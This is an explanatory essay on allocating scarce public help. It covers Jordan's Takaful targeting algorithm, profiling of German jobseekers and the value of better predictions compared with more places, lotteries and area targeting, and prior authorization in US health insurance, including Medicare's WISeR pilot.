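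Human Rights Watch's *Automated Neglect* (2023) draws on 70 interviews, 36 of them with people who had applied for Takaful. Abdelhameed, who works in a coffee shop, earned 250 dinars a month and spent 460. He could submit the form only after lowering the expenses he listed to match his income. Mariam's family, in one of the country's poorest villages, lost its payments in 2022. She blames their car, which they use to carry water and sometimes cannot afford to fuel. The algorithm also counts only the Jordanian members of a household, so a Jordanian woman whose husband and children are foreign appears to have a much smaller family than she really has.

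The fund replied that applicants may list expenses up to about 20 percent above their income and that none of the 57 indicators excludes anyone on its own. But it conceded that a family automatically fails if it has a car under five years old or a business valued at 3,000 dinars or more. The World Bank called Takaful one of the most redistributive and cost-effective programmes in the country. That may be true even if every complaint is accurate, because a programme can send most of its money to poor families and still treat many others badly. The interviews show how the ranking fails people, but they don't measure how often it does.

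Applicants also resented their neighbours. Amos Toh, a researcher on the report, told Braunschweiger (2023) in *How Flawed Policies Lead to Flawed Technology* that several people asked why they had been refused when people they knew to be better off were getting money. They had no way to find out, because the fund keeps the full list of indicators and their weights secret. Hanna and Olken explain why governments do this with the example of Colombia, where more and more households reported scores just below the cut-off as the formula became known. They also calculated that, for a typical range of cut-offs, a test treats similar households differently up to about 30 percent of the time in Indonesia and 20 percent in Peru.

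A better formula could treat an old car more sensibly, and new rules could count foreign children. But the programme reaches only a small fraction of the households below the official poverty line, so it would turn away poor families even if it ranked them perfectly. Human Rights Watch wants Jordan to pay benefits to all children, disabled people and older people instead. The consultancy Development Pathways estimates that a modest version would cost 280 million dinars in its first year, less than 1 percent of national income, rising to slightly above 2 percent by 2035.

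### A bigger budget, or taxing the money back

The case for targeting depends heavily on the budget being fixed. In the region of a million people, a universal scheme would need a budget of 60 million instead of 30 million to send the poor 18 million. Every poor person would then get 60. Hanna and Olken accept that voters may support a larger programme if everyone gets something from it, and that universal payments look better the more the budget grows as a result, but they do not measure how much it would grow. The effect is more plausible for a permanent child benefit than for a charity's emergency grant.

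Toh argues that rich people would return the money through progressive taxes. This is hard where few people pay income tax. Olken told the American Economic Association, citing a colleague's research, that only 15 percent of people in developing countries do. If the region could recover the whole payment from the richest 15 percent and share it among everyone else, the payment would rise from 30 to about 35, and the poor would receive 10.6 million in total, still far below 18 million. Taxes on spending reach more people, but they take roughly the same proportion from everyone, so a government can't use them to recover the payment only from the better-off. The argument for universal payments becomes stronger as more workers move into formal jobs and the tax office learns more about incomes.

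### Paying whole areas

A government can also pay everyone in poor areas, much as American schools in poor districts can feed all their pupils. Families then cannot qualify by hiding assets. *What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* (2026) uses surveys from 34 countries, home to 76 percent of the world's extremely poor people, to estimate the annual cost of reducing the share of people living on less than $2.15 a day to 1 percent in each country. Paying households different amounts, based on characteristics that officials can verify, would cost $211 billion. Paying everyone in a country the same amount would cost about $370 billion, and varying the amount only by area would cost about $306 billion. Varying payments by area would therefore achieve about 40 percent of the saving from varying them by household, without any data on individual households.

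Poverty maps no longer depend entirely on a recent census. *Geographic microtargeting of social assistance with high-resolution poverty maps* describes models that learn from places with survey data and estimate wealth in places without any. Such maps helped direct emergency payments to a million people in Nigeria, according to J-PAL.

Targeting by area works best when poor people live apart from richer ones. Across the whole of Togo, paying the poorest cantons would have missed 52 percent of the poorest people, almost the same as the phone model's 50 percent. Within the 100 poorest cantons, where most people are poor, it would have missed 67 percent, close to a random draw. Targeting by area in Cox's Bazar also did little better than chance. Area targeting can therefore help a government decide where to spend, but it is much less useful for identifying which neighbours need the money most.

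The 34-country study finds that in some of the poorest countries, equal payments cost little more than the best targeted ones because most households are extremely poor. Elsewhere, the cost of targeting rises steeply as the poverty rate approaches zero. Togo could reduce extreme poverty to 1 percent much more cheaply by targeting, but to be sure of reaching every poor household, it would in effect have to pay everyone.

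## More places or better predictions for Germany's jobseekers

Togo's relief programme had money for a fixed number of people, so the government could reach more of the poorest only by choosing recipients better. An employment office can often also hire more caseworkers and help more people.

In German records, about 15 percent of unemployment spells last more than a year, the country's legal threshold for long-term unemployment. Caseworkers cannot give every new jobseeker intensive help, so offices try to identify early who is likely to stay unemployed that long. Many countries test or use *profiling*, in which a statistical model predicts this from a person's work and benefit history. US law has required states to do it since 1993. Austria developed a profiling tool that raised concerns about bias by gender and citizenship, according to Liu and colleagues. Germany has debated such tools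 since the early 2000s but still relies on caseworkers' judgment, so the German research simulates a system the country does not have.

### How many of the worst-off an office reaches

Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025), in *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, built a framework for choosing between more places and better predictions. An office ranks jobseekers by how badly it expects them to do, then interviews people from the top of the list until it runs out of places. The framework has four quantities:

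- α (alpha) is the office's capacity, the share of all jobseekers it can interview.
- β (beta) is the target share, the worst-off fraction of jobseekers it wants to find.
- R² is the share of the variation in outcomes that the predictions explain, from 0 for useless predictions to 1 for perfect ones.
- V is the share of the worst-off who get an interview.

If outcomes and prediction errors both follow bell curves, then

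V = Φ₂(Φ⁻¹(α), Φ⁻¹(β); ρ) / β, with ρ = √R².

Φ⁻¹ turns a share of people into a cut-off on a standard bell curve. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.2) is −0.84, because 20 percent of people fall below that point. The office interviews everyone whose predicted outcome is below the cut-off for α, and the worst-off are those whose actual outcome is below the cut-off for β. Φ₂ is the share of all jobseekers below both cut-offs. It depends on ρ (rho), the correlation between predictions and outcomes. Dividing Φ₂ by β gives the share of the worst-off who are interviewed.

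Suppose an office has 100,000 jobseekers, wants to find the worst-off 20,000 and can interview 20,000, so α and β are both 0.2. If R² is 0.25, ρ is 0.5 and Φ₂ is about 0.087. Dividing Φ₂ by 0.2 gives a V of 44 percent. The office reaches about 8,700 of the worst-off, and its other 11,300 interviews go to people outside the target group.

| Share of jobseekers interviewed | Worst-off reached, random choice | Worst-off reached, R² = 0.25 | Worst-off reached, R² = 0.45 |
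|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 44% | 54% |
| 40% | 40% | 69% | 80% |
| 60% | 60% | 86% | 93% |
| 80% | 80% | 96% | 99% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Doubling the number of interviews would raise the share reached from 44 to 69 percent. Increasing R² by the same 0.2, to 0.45, would raise the share to only 54 percent.

### What the office should pay for

Before rounding, more places add 25.4 percentage points here and better predictions add 10.8, which gives a prediction-access ratio of about 2.4. The decision rule is to expand access if

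cost of more places / cost of better predictions < prediction-access ratio.

If an interview costs €100, the 20,000 extra interviews cost €2 million. By this rule, the office should pay for the interviews unless the better model costs less than about €850,000.

The rule works best for small changes, because each extra interview is less likely than the one before to find one of the worst-off. In the example, after 20,000 interviews the next person on the list has a 31 percent chance of being among the worst-off. The chance falls to 20 percent after 40,000 interviews and 7 percent after 80,000. The office could match the better model with about 7,500 extra interviews, which would cost €750,000, so the model saves money only if it costs less than that.

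A national agency also has a stronger case for investing in prediction than a small local office. With a million jobseekers, matching the better model would take 75,000 interviews and €7.5 million every year, but the model might cost little more to build than it would for a smaller office. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues leave fixed and recurring costs of this kind to future work.

When α is 1, the office interviews everyone, so everyone is below the first cut-off, Φ₂ equals β, and V is 1 whatever R² is. The office no longer needs a prediction, which makes removing the decision about whom to interview the limiting case of expanding access. The caseworker must still decide in each interview what help the person needs. In the example, the final 10,000 interviews would find only about 260 of the worst-off. Whether they are worth holding depends largely on whether an interview helps people who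 would soon have found work anyway, a benefit the formula does not include.

### What the German records show

Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues tested the framework on a sample of German labour market records covering 274,515 jobseekers and 553,980 spells of unemployment that began between 2010 and 2015. They trained a machine-learning model on spells from 2010 and 2011 to predict how many days each would last, up to two years. They then tested the model on spells from 2015, leaving a gap so that it used only outcomes an office would already have known by then.

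The model explained 15 percent of the variation, a typical result for predictions about people's lives. With enough places for 10 percent of jobseekers, it reached 28 percent of those who would be out of work for more than a year, and with places for 25 percent, it reached 56 percent. To reach three-quarters of the worst-off, an office had to interview the target share plus about another 25 percent of all jobseekers. If the target is the 15 percent who become long-term unemployed, that is about 40 percent in total.

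With R² at 0.15, the bell-curve formula gives about 23 percent instead of 28, and 47 percent instead of 56. Unemployment spells don't follow a bell curve, since most are short and a few are very long, so R² doesn't fully describe how well a model finds the longest ones. The formula is therefore a better guide to which option to choose than to the exact numbers an office should expect.

The researchers also simulated better predictions by shrinking all of the model's errors by the same proportion. A 10-point increase in capacity usually did more than a 10-point increase in R², and the advantage was largest when places were scarce. Real improvements are less even, because a new source of data may improve predictions for some groups and not others.

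A much simpler model, a decision tree with four levels of questions that fits on one sheet of paper, did nearly as well. Its R² was about 0.05 lower, and the share of the worst-off it reached was 1 to 8 percentage points lower, depending on capacity. An office can work out how many extra interviews would close that gap and compare their cost with that of running the complex model. Caseworkers can also understand the tree and explain it to jobseekers.

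The three researchers and Emily Aiken returned to German jobseekers in *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* and asked which data were worth collecting. They sorted the data into five groups, such as demographics, the last job and past dealings with the employment agency. Most of the improvement came from the agency's own records of earlier unemployment, benefits and training, and the other groups added little. The costs of linking records are unknown, so they assumed that each group cost as much as a 5-point increase in capacity. On that assumption, an office should first buy the most informative data, so that it isn't choosing at random, and then spend its money on places.

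All these figures count people reached, who may not go on to find jobs. Liu and colleagues describe a large pilot in which researchers gave randomly chosen caseworkers a tool that suggested the best programme for each jobseeker, but the caseworkers largely ignored it.

### Why accuracy matters most at the extremes

Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues call prediction a "first and last-mile effort" because improving it brings the largest gains when the existing predictions explain almost nothing or almost everything.

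In the example with 100,000 jobseekers, an office that chooses at random reaches 20 percent of the worst-off. Raising R² from 0 to 0.01 increases that to about 24 percent, while raising it from 0.25 to 0.26 adds only about 0.6 percentage points. The gains differ because V depends on the correlation ρ, which is the square root of R², so explaining 1 percent of the variation already gives a correlation of 0.1.

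At the other end, a model with an R² of 0.99 still makes errors about a tenth as large as the normal differences between people, because the size of a typical error depends on the square root of the unexplained variation. If the office has exactly as many places as there are worst-off people, those errors put some people on the wrong side of the cut-off, and the office reaches only about 94 percent of the worst-off. Removing the last 1 percent of unexplained variation adds the other 6 points. This gain depends on capacity closely matching need, since a few spare places would let the office reach most of the people it missed.

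Except at the extremes, adding places usually helps more than improving predictions. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues prove that a small increase in capacity helps at least as much as an equal increase in R² when R² is between 0.15 and 0.85, the target group's share of jobseekers (β) is between 0.03 and 0.5, and the office has no more places than there are people in the target group. But if a point of R² costs a quarter as much as a point of capacity, improving predictions is the better use of money in many more cases, though adding places is still better when places are very scarce.

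### Perdomo's rule for very scarce help

The ratio comes from Perdomo (2024), in *The Relative Value of Prediction in Algorithmic Decision Making*, which deals with a different goal. There the planner wants the largest total benefit, and people differ in how much they gain from help. If μ is the average gain, σ is how widely gains vary and γ is √R², the total benefit per person in the population is

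αμ + γσφ(z),

where z is the bell-curve cut-off that leaves a share α above it and φ(z) is the height of the curve there. The first term is what a random choice would achieve, and the second is what prediction adds.

A small increase in access adds μ + γσz per unit of α, and a small increase in accuracy adds σφ(z) per unit of γ. When α is small, φ(z) is roughly α × z. If μ is also small compared with σ, the ratio of the first gain to the second is approximately γ/α, or √R²/α.

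For a programme with places for 2 percent of people and an R² of 0.16, γ is 0.4 and the ratio is about 20. Adding places for another percentage point of people is therefore worth about twenty times as much as raising γ from 0.40 to 0.41, so the planner should improve the model only if that costs less than a twentieth as much as adding the places. The result holds for α below 5 percent, is accurate to within a factor of four, and measures accuracy by γ instead of R². It also gives 2.5 for the earlier example, but this is close to 2.4 only by coincidence, since the office in that example has far more places and a different goal.

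The same equation shows that prediction adds little when nearly everyone gains about the same from training. Suppose jobseekers gain €1,000 on average, and individual gains typically vary by only €100 either way. An office with places for one in five jobseekers would then get 88 percent of the best possible result by choosing at random. Improving the training raises μ, the average gain. Perdomo finds that when places are scarce, this brings gains of about the same order as better prediction, and both are much smaller than the gains from expanding access.

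Perdomo limits these conclusions to programmes that meet three conditions. First, most additional recipients must gain from what the planner hands out. Second, the planner must know what more places and better predictions cost, and how much privacy people lose when more data is collected about them. Third, the statistical model must be well specified, meaning here that it correctly describes how much each person gains from help. An employment office can't easily check this third condition, because its records show how long people stayed unemployed but not how long they would have without help. The people at highest risk may also not be the ones whom training helps most.

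The best split between surveys and payments also depends on how the planner defines success. *Meta-Design* simulated an Ethiopian cash programme that had survey data on 20 percent of households and paid 5 percent of them. Judged by the number of poor households it reached, the programme was already dividing its money well. When the simulation instead gave more weight to money that went to the very poorest, as Hanna and Olken did for Indonesia and Peru, the programme should have spent more on surveys and less on payments. Choosing accurately has a larger benefit when a very poor household counts for much more than one just under the poverty line.

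### Why the result does not apply to harms

The formula for V has no penalty for choosing the wrong person. That is reasonable for an interview with a caseworker, which at worst wastes an hour. If a court used the same formula for jailing defendants before trial, it would get a perfect score by jailing everyone. To remove a decision about a punishment, a government has to reduce α to 0, so that nobody is punished, and accept the harm that the punishment would have prevented.

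Invasive medical tests are a harder case because they help some patients and harm others. If the harm of testing one patient is a tenth of the gain from finding one case, the test is worth doing only for people with more than a 10 percent chance of having the disease. Testing people with a lower chance does more harm than good on average, even if the test is free. Better predictions also matter more here than they do for a benefit, because they spare healthy people the test as well as helping to find the sick.

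### Interviewing only the doubtful cases

An office can also combine predictions with checks. In *The Limits of AI-Driven Allocation*, Cortes-Gomez, Patiño and colleagues (2026) start from the fact that even a perfect risk score misclassifies some people. Two people with the same records may both have a true risk of 60 percent, and only one of them may turn out to need help. An in-person check can tell them apart when more data of the same kind cannot.

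They prove that a planner with a limited number of checks should not use them on the people with the highest scores, who should get help straight away, or on those with the lowest. The checks should go to people around the point where the places would otherwise run out. When the planner can divide one budget between checks and places, the upper limit for checking depends only on their costs:

risk above which to help without checking = 1 − (cost of a check / cost of a place).

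If a check costs €100 and a training place costs €1,000, checking someone saves more than it costs only if their risk is below 90 percent. Checking someone with a 95 percent risk avoids a wasted place only one time in twenty, which saves €50 on average. Checking someone with a 60 percent risk saves €400 on average.

The researchers tried this on US census data. They had places for 30 percent of people and aimed to give them to those with incomes of $50,000 or less. When they used the score alone, 65 percent of the places went to the right people. With as many checks as places, 80 percent did. In a search for landmines in a Colombian municipality, the corresponding figures were 39 and 70 percent.

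This approach removes the check for people at both ends of the list and keeps it for those in the middle. It assumes that a check reveals the truth. That suits poverty or landmines better than long-term unemployment, because no interview can show what will happen a year from now. The approach also doesn't account for the check's effect on people, since some who need help will miss the appointment, as the studies of benefit paperwork showed.

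### Helping whole schools and neighbourhoods

A programme can avoid predictions about individuals by choosing a school or neighbourhood and helping everyone in it. Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2024), in *Allocation Requires Prediction Only if Inequality Is Low*, compared this approach with individual prediction in a mathematical model. They found that prediction did better only when differences between the schools or neighbourhoods were small or the budget was large. When one school is much worse off than the rest, helping everyone in it reaches many of the people in need. *Meta-Design* cites a study of Wisconsin schools which found that the state's early warning system could deliver much of its value without predicting each pupil's risk of dropping out.

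Mashiat, Fowler and Das (2025), in *Who Pays the RENT?*, reached a different conclusion about visits to tenants at risk of eviction in St. Louis. They argue that the model by Shirali, Abebe and Hardt favours targeting whole units in two ways. It counts the cost of finding people only for individual targeting, and it assumes that a programme for a whole unit can still skip its best-off members. It also leaves out travel, which is a large part of the cost of going door to door.

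Whether volunteers find more high-risk households by using a forecast or by visiting a whole neighbourhood depends on how concentrated those households are and how much time volunteers spend travelling. Suppose a city has ten neighbourhoods of 100 households each, 100 of the 1,000 households are at high risk, and volunteers can make 100 visits. If half the households selected by a forecast are at high risk, volunteers find 50. If they instead visit everyone in one neighbourhood, they find 60 when 60 of the high-risk households are there, but only 20 when 20 are. Travel reduces the number they find using the forecast, because volunteers who cross the city between visits might manage only 60 visits and find 30 high-risk households.

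St. Louis is one of the most segregated cities in the United States, so Mashiat and colleagues expected high-risk homes to be close together. The court records showed that they were quite spread out, and individual targeting would reach considerably more high-risk households than canvassing by neighbourhood. This doesn't show how many evictions the volunteers' visits would prevent.

Casacuberta and Hardt (2026) show in *Good Allocations from Bad Estimates* that a planner choosing between units can reach a nearly optimal allocation even with extremely coarse estimates of how much each unit would benefit. The planner only needs to know which units are above the cut-off, and mixing up two units with almost the same benefit barely reduces the total benefit. *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* (2026) extends the comparison between units and individuals to planners who have limited data, including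 those who must protect people's privacy.

### Drawing lots

When there are too few places, a ranking can give one person a place and the next person none, even if their predicted risks are 50.1 and 49.9 percent. Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, argue that this is often unfair. Following the philosopher John Broome, they hold that everyone with a claim to a scarce good should have a chance of getting it. They also worry that if many organisations make the same choices, the same people will lose out everywhere and nobody will learn how they would have done.

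In the example with 100,000 jobseekers, a lottery for all the places would cut the share of the worst-off whom the office reaches from 44 to 20 percent. A lottery only near the cut-off would reduce that share far less. The office could interview the first 15,000 people on its list and draw lots among the next 10,000 for the last 5,000 places. It would then reach only about 90 fewer of the worst-off than the 8,700 it would reach without a lottery, because predictions this weak barely distinguish between people in the middle of the list. The office could also compare the winners with the losers to find out whether its interviews work.

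Drawing lots for interviews does not shorten the queue. An office that could pay for 5,000 more interviews would do better to hold them, so that those jobseekers would not have to depend on a draw.

### Waiting for a better prediction

An office can improve its predictions by waiting, since someone who has been out of work for six months is easier to assess than someone who lost her job yesterday. Shirali, Procaccia and Abebe (2025), in *The Hidden Cost of Waiting for Accurate Predictions*, modelled the downside of waiting. In their model, each person has a fixed chance of some bad outcome, such as eviction, in every period. In each period, the planner sees either a new warning sign or none from each person, and ranks people by their number of signs so far. People who suffer the bad outcome leave the group, and the planner can no longer help them.

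If 100 tenants each have a 20 percent chance of eviction every month and another 100 each have a 2 percent chance, about 26 of the first group and 89 of the second will still be in their homes after six months. By then the planner knows much more about each remaining tenant, but most of those who needed help have been evicted. The risk ranking can also get worse, because the tenants who were easiest to identify have gone and the rest are more alike. Shirali, Procaccia and Abebe show that a planner who must spend the whole budget at once should act earlier when people's risks differ widely or when the budget is large.

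Only part of this applies to jobseekers. Most people who leave an unemployment register early have found work, so a growing share of those who remain need help, and they become easier to identify. An office that waited eleven months would know almost exactly who was about to become long-term unemployed, but it would have lost eleven months in which it might have prevented this. If it had enough caseworkers to see everyone in the first month, it could act early without having to predict who would need help.

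## Prior approval of medical treatment

A needless operation costs an insurer thousands of dollars and may harm the patient, so American insurers require doctors to get approval before providing many drugs and procedures. Under this process, called *prior authorization*, the doctor submits medical records and a form explaining why the patient needs the treatment. The insurer checks the request against its criteria and approves or refuses it. Without approval, the patient generally has to pay the full price.

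A request for prior approval of a drug usually gets an answer in one to five working days. About a third of doctors have at least one employee who works only on prior approval requests, according to a survey that Brot, Burn and colleagues (2024) cite in *Rationing Medicine Through Bureaucracy*.

Software now handles much of the work, and can compare a patient's diagnosis and past treatments with the insurer's criteria and approve the request immediately if they match. CMS's *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications (RFA)* (2025) mentions a Massachusetts pilot in which an AI tool could process 88 percent of requests for hip and knee procedures in real time. According to the USC Schaeffer Center, many insurers hire technology firms to decide requests in Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to government insurance for older and disabled people.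 Reports of blanket refusals made with the help of AI have increased and have led to lawsuits and congressional investigations, according to *Medicare advantage becoming a disadvantage with use of artificial intelligence* (Raza, Gerke and Silcox, 2026).

### Medicare's WISeR pilot

Traditional Medicare, in which the government pays doctors' bills itself, had rarely required prior authorization. In 2023 the requirement applied to less than 1 percent of spending on Part B, which pays for doctors' services and outpatient care, according to Ohio State University's *New Medicare coverage model broadens prior authorization requirements*. In January 2026 CMS began a six-year prior authorization pilot called WISeR in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Yaver (2026) points out in *Fraud Prevention or Administrative Burden?* that CMS had announced the pilot within days of celebrating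 a pledge by private insurers to cut back their own use of prior authorization.

WISeR covers more than a dozen procedures that CMS considers prone to fraud or waste, including epidural steroid injections for back pain, electrical nerve stimulators and, in some regions, skin substitutes for chronic wounds. A doctor may treat a patient without requesting approval first, but a private company then reviews the claim before Medicare pays. The company's software may approve a request on its own, but a clinician must review every refusal. Doctors can resubmit a refused request as often as they like.

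One company handles each region, and CMS pays it a percentage of what Medicare saves on requests that never lead to a paid claim. Suppose the average claim for a procedure is $5,000, Medicare would have refused 3 percent of such claims anyway, and the company's share is 10 percent. The company then earns $485 from a refusal that stands and nothing from an approval. If the doctor goes ahead with the procedure, bills Medicare and wins an appeal, CMS takes the money back. CMS also pays companies less if they do badly on quality measures, which include audits of their decisions. But a doctor who gives up after a wrong refusal never appeals, so the company keeps the $485 unless an audit finds the mistake.

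The first months went badly. Hanson, in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear*, describes letters in which CMS confronted four of the six contractors. The New Jersey company had 459 cases waiting for a decision letter, some for 23 days, although its agreement allowed three. The Ohio company's website was still not working a month after it was due to open. A survey of 16 hospitals in Washington State found that approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures that patients used to get within about two weeks. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, sued to obtain the documents, and Cohen (2026), in *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment*, says they include reports of harm to patients. Hanson notes that the letters do not establish that anyone lost necessary care.

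These delays are administrative failures that better companies might avoid. The effect on how much care doctors provide is harder to attribute to early administrative problems. University of Minnesota's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot test led to an immediate drop in use* describes a study comparing health records from the six states with records from the rest of the country, for two years before the launch and six months after. Steroid injections fell by 15 percent relative to other states, and the other targeted services fell by about 20 percent. Services that CMS had planned to include but left out did not decline, which suggests that prior approval caused the drop.

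The drop in injections shrank from about 21 percent in the first quarter to 9 percent in the second, while the drop in other services shrank only from 21 to 18 percent. The researchers think the companies may have solved their problems, or doctors may have learned what the forms require. The researchers could not tell whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary.

The future of the WISeR pilot depends on Congress. In June a House committee approved a ban on funding it, but that bill stalled. In July the Senate voted 50 to 46 against taking up a repeal. The temporary spending law that keeps the pilot going expires on 11 December.

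### Drug plans chosen by lot

The best evidence on the effects of prior authorization comes from Medicare's drug benefit. Private plans provide the benefit, and each plan decides which drugs need approval. In New York in 2009, for example, nine plans charged people on low incomes no premium. Six covered the cholesterol drug Lipitor, and two of those required approval for it.

People on low incomes pay almost nothing for covered drugs. If their plan closes or becomes too expensive for the subsidy, Medicare moves them to a randomly chosen plan unless they pick one themselves. Brot and colleagues found that 91 percent stayed in the plan Medicare assigned, so two similar patients could face different rules for the same drug by chance. They used records from 2007 to 2015 to compare such patients within the same region and year, and controlled for each plan's rules on similar drugs.

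Requiring approval cut the number of people who took a drug by 26.9 percent. About half of the people who went without it because of the requirement took another drug of the same type, and the other half took none. Sicker patients were more likely to switch. Among people with at least five chronic conditions, substitutes replaced 79 percent of the lost use, compared with 38 percent among people with no chronic conditions. The researchers suspect that some patients learn at the pharmacy that they need approval and never go back to the doctor. In one industry survey, 83 percent of approval requests began only after a patient had tried to pick up the drug.

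The researchers then simulated a ban on prior authorization and found that drug spending would rise by $96 per person a year, or 3.6 percent, while paperwork costs would fall by about $10. They could not see the requests, so they took a cost of about $22 per request and a refusal rate of 4 percent from earlier studies. Even if a request cost $200 and insurers refused 15 percent of them, the savings from prior authorization would roughly cover the paperwork.

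It is much less clear whether the savings justify the lost treatment. Brot and colleagues estimated what patients would have paid for the drugs they went without from the behaviour of people whose drug costs dropped when they joined the low-income scheme. If the check deters the patients who value a drug least, the loss is about $56 per person a year, less than the net saving of $86. If it deters patients at random, the loss is about $207. The study found no clear effect on health, but its estimates were too imprecise to rule out serious harm or a real benefit.

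### Patients whose doctors never ask

Suppose 100 patients would take a drug if it didn't need prior approval, and about 73 take it when it does. If the insurer refuses 4 percent of requests, it received about 76 and refused 3. Nobody requested approval for the other 24, because the doctor prescribed something else or didn't bother to ask, or because the patient gave up. An investigator who examined every refusal and found all of them wrong would have found only 3 of the 27 patients whom the approval requirement kept from taking the drug.

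The split between refusals and requests never made depends on the assumed refusal rate. At 15 percent, the insurer would have received 86 requests and refused 13, so about half of the effect would still come from requests that nobody made. As with benefit applications, a perfect reviewer could correct only the refusals. This is why Brot and colleagues reject the argument that high approval rates show prior authorization has little effect on what patients get.

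Doctors may not request approval because they have read the criteria and seen that the patient doesn't meet them. The check is then working as intended, since the insurer would rightly have refused. But doctors may also lack time for the form and so never make a request that the insurer would have approved. Alpert and Sun (2025), in *Managing Drug Use Through Administrative Burden*, separated the two cases using drugs for attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) in Pennsylvania's Medicaid programme. Some insurers there require approval for an ADHD drug only below or only above a certain age. They compared children on either side of these cut-offs, using insurers without the same cut-off as a control.

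Requiring approval cut the use of the drugs by 14.7 percent. Alpert and Sun had obtained the insurers' approval criteria from the state, so they could work out which children were likely to qualify. Any fall among children who qualified had to come from the hassle of seeking approval, because the insurer would have approved the drugs. Among the other children, refusals and the expectation of refusal also reduced use. Both effects were significant, but hassle accounted for more of the fall.

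Making the form easier may therefore help more children than making the decision more accurate. If software could fill in the form from the patient's records in seconds, most of the hassle would disappear and the insurer would still receive the same information. The hassle would no longer deter doctors from requesting doubtful prescriptions, but the insurer could still refuse those requests.

### Exempting trusted doctors

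Under a *gold card* scheme, an insurer stops requiring prior approval from doctors whose requests it almost always approves. Texas's 2021 law, the best known, requires an insurer to exempt a doctor from prior authorization for a service if it has approved at least 90 percent of her recent requests for that service. CMS was considering the same threshold for WISeR, and would withdraw an exemption if a later review of claims showed that the doctor had started billing for things Medicare does not cover.

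A gold card replaces many decisions about patients with one decision about each doctor, and that decision can also be wrong. Suppose a doctor makes ten requests in the review period. If the insurer would approve 80 percent of her requests in the long run, she has a 38 percent chance of getting nine or ten approvals and earning an exemption. A doctor whose long-run rate is 95 percent has a 9 percent chance of not earning one. With a hundred requests each, both chances fall to about 1 percent or less. The scheme therefore works best for specialists who often request the same service, and many other doctors make too few requests for any one service to qualify.

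A deeper problem with the 90 percent threshold is that the insurer measures a doctor's approval rate while she knows it is checking. A surgeon may have a rate of 98 percent because she requests approval only for patients who clearly qualify, and she may become less strict once she is exempt. There is little evidence on how exempt doctors behave. An insurer could find out by comparing the following year's orders from doctors who just reached 90 percent with those from doctors who just missed it.

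### Dropping the check or changing the payment

Insurers can also stop checking a service altogether, whoever orders it. According to Tradeoffs' *Could Health Insurance Bureaucracy Be a Good Thing?* (2023), several large insurers had recently reduced their use of prior authorization. Undark (2026) reports that in 2025 private insurers promised the Trump administration that by 2026 they would drop the approval requirement for some services, including common ones such as colonoscopies and cataract surgery. The promise doesn't show what effect the change had. Nor does a count of the billing codes an insurer has dropped, since it could drop hundreds that doctors rarely use.

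In simulations, Brot and colleagues found that the existing checks on drugs saved about ten times what they cost in paperwork, because plans mostly applied them to expensive drugs that few people take. Extending the checks to every other covered drug would cost more in paperwork than it saved, and about 91 percent of the people it deterred would take no drug of that type at all. A check on a cheap and common treatment with no close substitute is therefore the first one to remove.

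In *Ban Prior Authorization*, Garden-Monheit and Freer (2026) argue that prior approval should end completely because insurers use it to raise profits by denying necessary care. Medicare Advantage plans do have a motive for this, because the government pays them a fixed amount per member and they keep much of what they don't spend. A ban would end wrongful refusals of approval and the hassle that stops doctors from requesting it. But it would leave the doctor's judgment unchecked until after the treatment, when an insurer can still audit the claim and refuse to pay. Insurers already do this for hospital stays, which involve too many separate services to approve one by one.

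An insurer can also avoid individual decisions by not covering a treatment at all. In the Medicare data, when an identical generic was available, plans excluded the brand-name drug 57 percent of the time on average. Reviewing individual requests for these drugs would make little sense, because almost no patient needs the more expensive version. The few who do must pay for it themselves or persuade the plan to make an exception.

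Changing the price may save the most money. Since January 2026, Medicare has paid standard national rates for skin substitutes, which are also on the WISeR list. CMS expects this to cut spending on them by nearly 90 percent in 2026. KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare’s New WISeR Model* says the effect will probably far exceed that of prior authorization, which has no direct influence on prices and applies in only a few states. Setting the new rates required no judgment about any patient. If the rates are too low, some clinics may stop offering skin substitutes to people whose wounds would heal with them.

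A fixed payment for treating a patient's back pain for a year would go further, because an extra injection would bring the doctor no extra money. Medicare would have less reason to check whether the patient needed it. But the doctor would profit from doing too little, so someone would have to look for patients who should have had an injection and didn't.

### Two services with the same approval rate

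An invented example shows why the approval rate is a poor guide to which checks to drop. The table covers 1,000 patients for each of two services, all of whom would have the treatment if nobody checked. Each request costs $25 in paperwork.

| | Routine scan, $1,000 | Implant, $10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who do not need it | 20 | 300 |
| No request, patient does not need it | 10 | 280 |
| No request, patient needs it | 20 | 20 |
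| Requests | 970 | 700 |
| Refused, all correctly | 10 | 7 |
| Approval rate | 99% | 99% |
| Paperwork | $24,250 | $17,500 |
| Saved on needless treatment | $20,000 | $2,870,000 |

The check on the scan costs more in paperwork than it saves on needless scans, and 20 patients who need a scan don't get one. The check on the implant prevents 287 needless operations, but only 7 of them show up as refusals. An executive who dropped both checks because the insurer approved 99 percent of requests would be right about the scan, but the insurer would have to pay for 307 more implants, only 20 of which patients needed.

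| Option | Routine scan | Implant |
|---|---|---|
| More accurate reviewer | No gain, because the reviewer makes no mistakes now | Stops 13 more needless implants |
| Exempting doctors above 90% | Almost the same as dropping the check | Also almost the same as dropping the check |
| Dropping the check | Net cost of about $790 for each patient who gains a needed scan | Net cost of about $153,000 for each patient who gains a needed implant |
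| Lower price or fixed payment | Little to gain | Weakens the motive for needless implants, but may also reduce needed ones |

A shorter form might help the 20 patients in each group whose doctors never asked for approval, but a more accurate reviewer or an investigation of refusals would not. Gold cards work worst where deterrence works best, because they exempt nearly every doctor who orders the implant, based on requests made while the insurer was reviewing them.

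The insurer may still want to keep the check on the scan. Brot and colleagues use an industry survey that put an insurer's cost of processing a request at about $4, with doctors bearing most of the remaining cost. The insurer in the example would therefore spend about $3,900 on the check and save $40,000 by not paying for 40 scans. Half of that saving would come from scans that patients needed. Insurers probably shouldn't be the only ones to choose which checks to drop.

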